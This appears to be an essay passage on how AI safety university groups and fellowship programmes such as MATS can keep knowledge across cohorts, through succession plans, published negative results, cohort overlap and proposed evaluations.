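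*Student groups should prioritize succession planning* recommends checklists for recurring tasks such as running a retreat. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* also calls for a succession plan with clear documentation, and advises groups to protect the time of members who do important research. Those goals conflict if the best researchers are also the only people who know how the group works.

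Literature reviews are the obvious way to keep newcomers from repeating earlier work, and AI tools make older papers much easier to find. But newcomers still have to suspect that relevant work exists before they search for it, and a search won't turn up failed attempts that nobody wrote down.

Publishing negative results would help with that. Suppose a failed project took 400 hours and a short account of it takes ten to write. If there is a one-in-ten chance that another team would try the same thing, and an even chance that the team would find the account, it saves 20 hours on average. The field gains, but the fellow who would write the account may prefer to spend those ten hours on a job application, so programmes might have to require such accounts.

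These accounts should describe exactly what the researchers tried, because a beginner's failure is weak evidence that an idea is bad. For example, the Livermore laboratory's first two nuclear tests failed in 1953, and its first hydrogen bomb test produced less than a tenth of the expected yield, but the laboratory succeeded in 1955.

Research managers who stay longer than the fellows can remember what several cohorts tried. Alumni networks help newcomers find the person who ran an old experiment. Longer fellowships also create overlap between cohorts. MATS now starts a cohort roughly every four months, so a fellow who does the 12-week programme and a six-month extension overlaps with the next cohort for about five months. Whether the two groups talk about failed experiments depends on the mentor and the office.

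There seems to be little direct evidence on whether any of these measures preserve knowledge. MATS could ask departing fellows what they tried and abandoned, and count how often later fellows unknowingly try the same thing. Kairos could record which student groups had old and new organisers work together, and check which are still active two years later. Well-run groups are more likely to plan handovers anyway, so a fairer test would offer extra help with succession to a random half of the groups before the rest.
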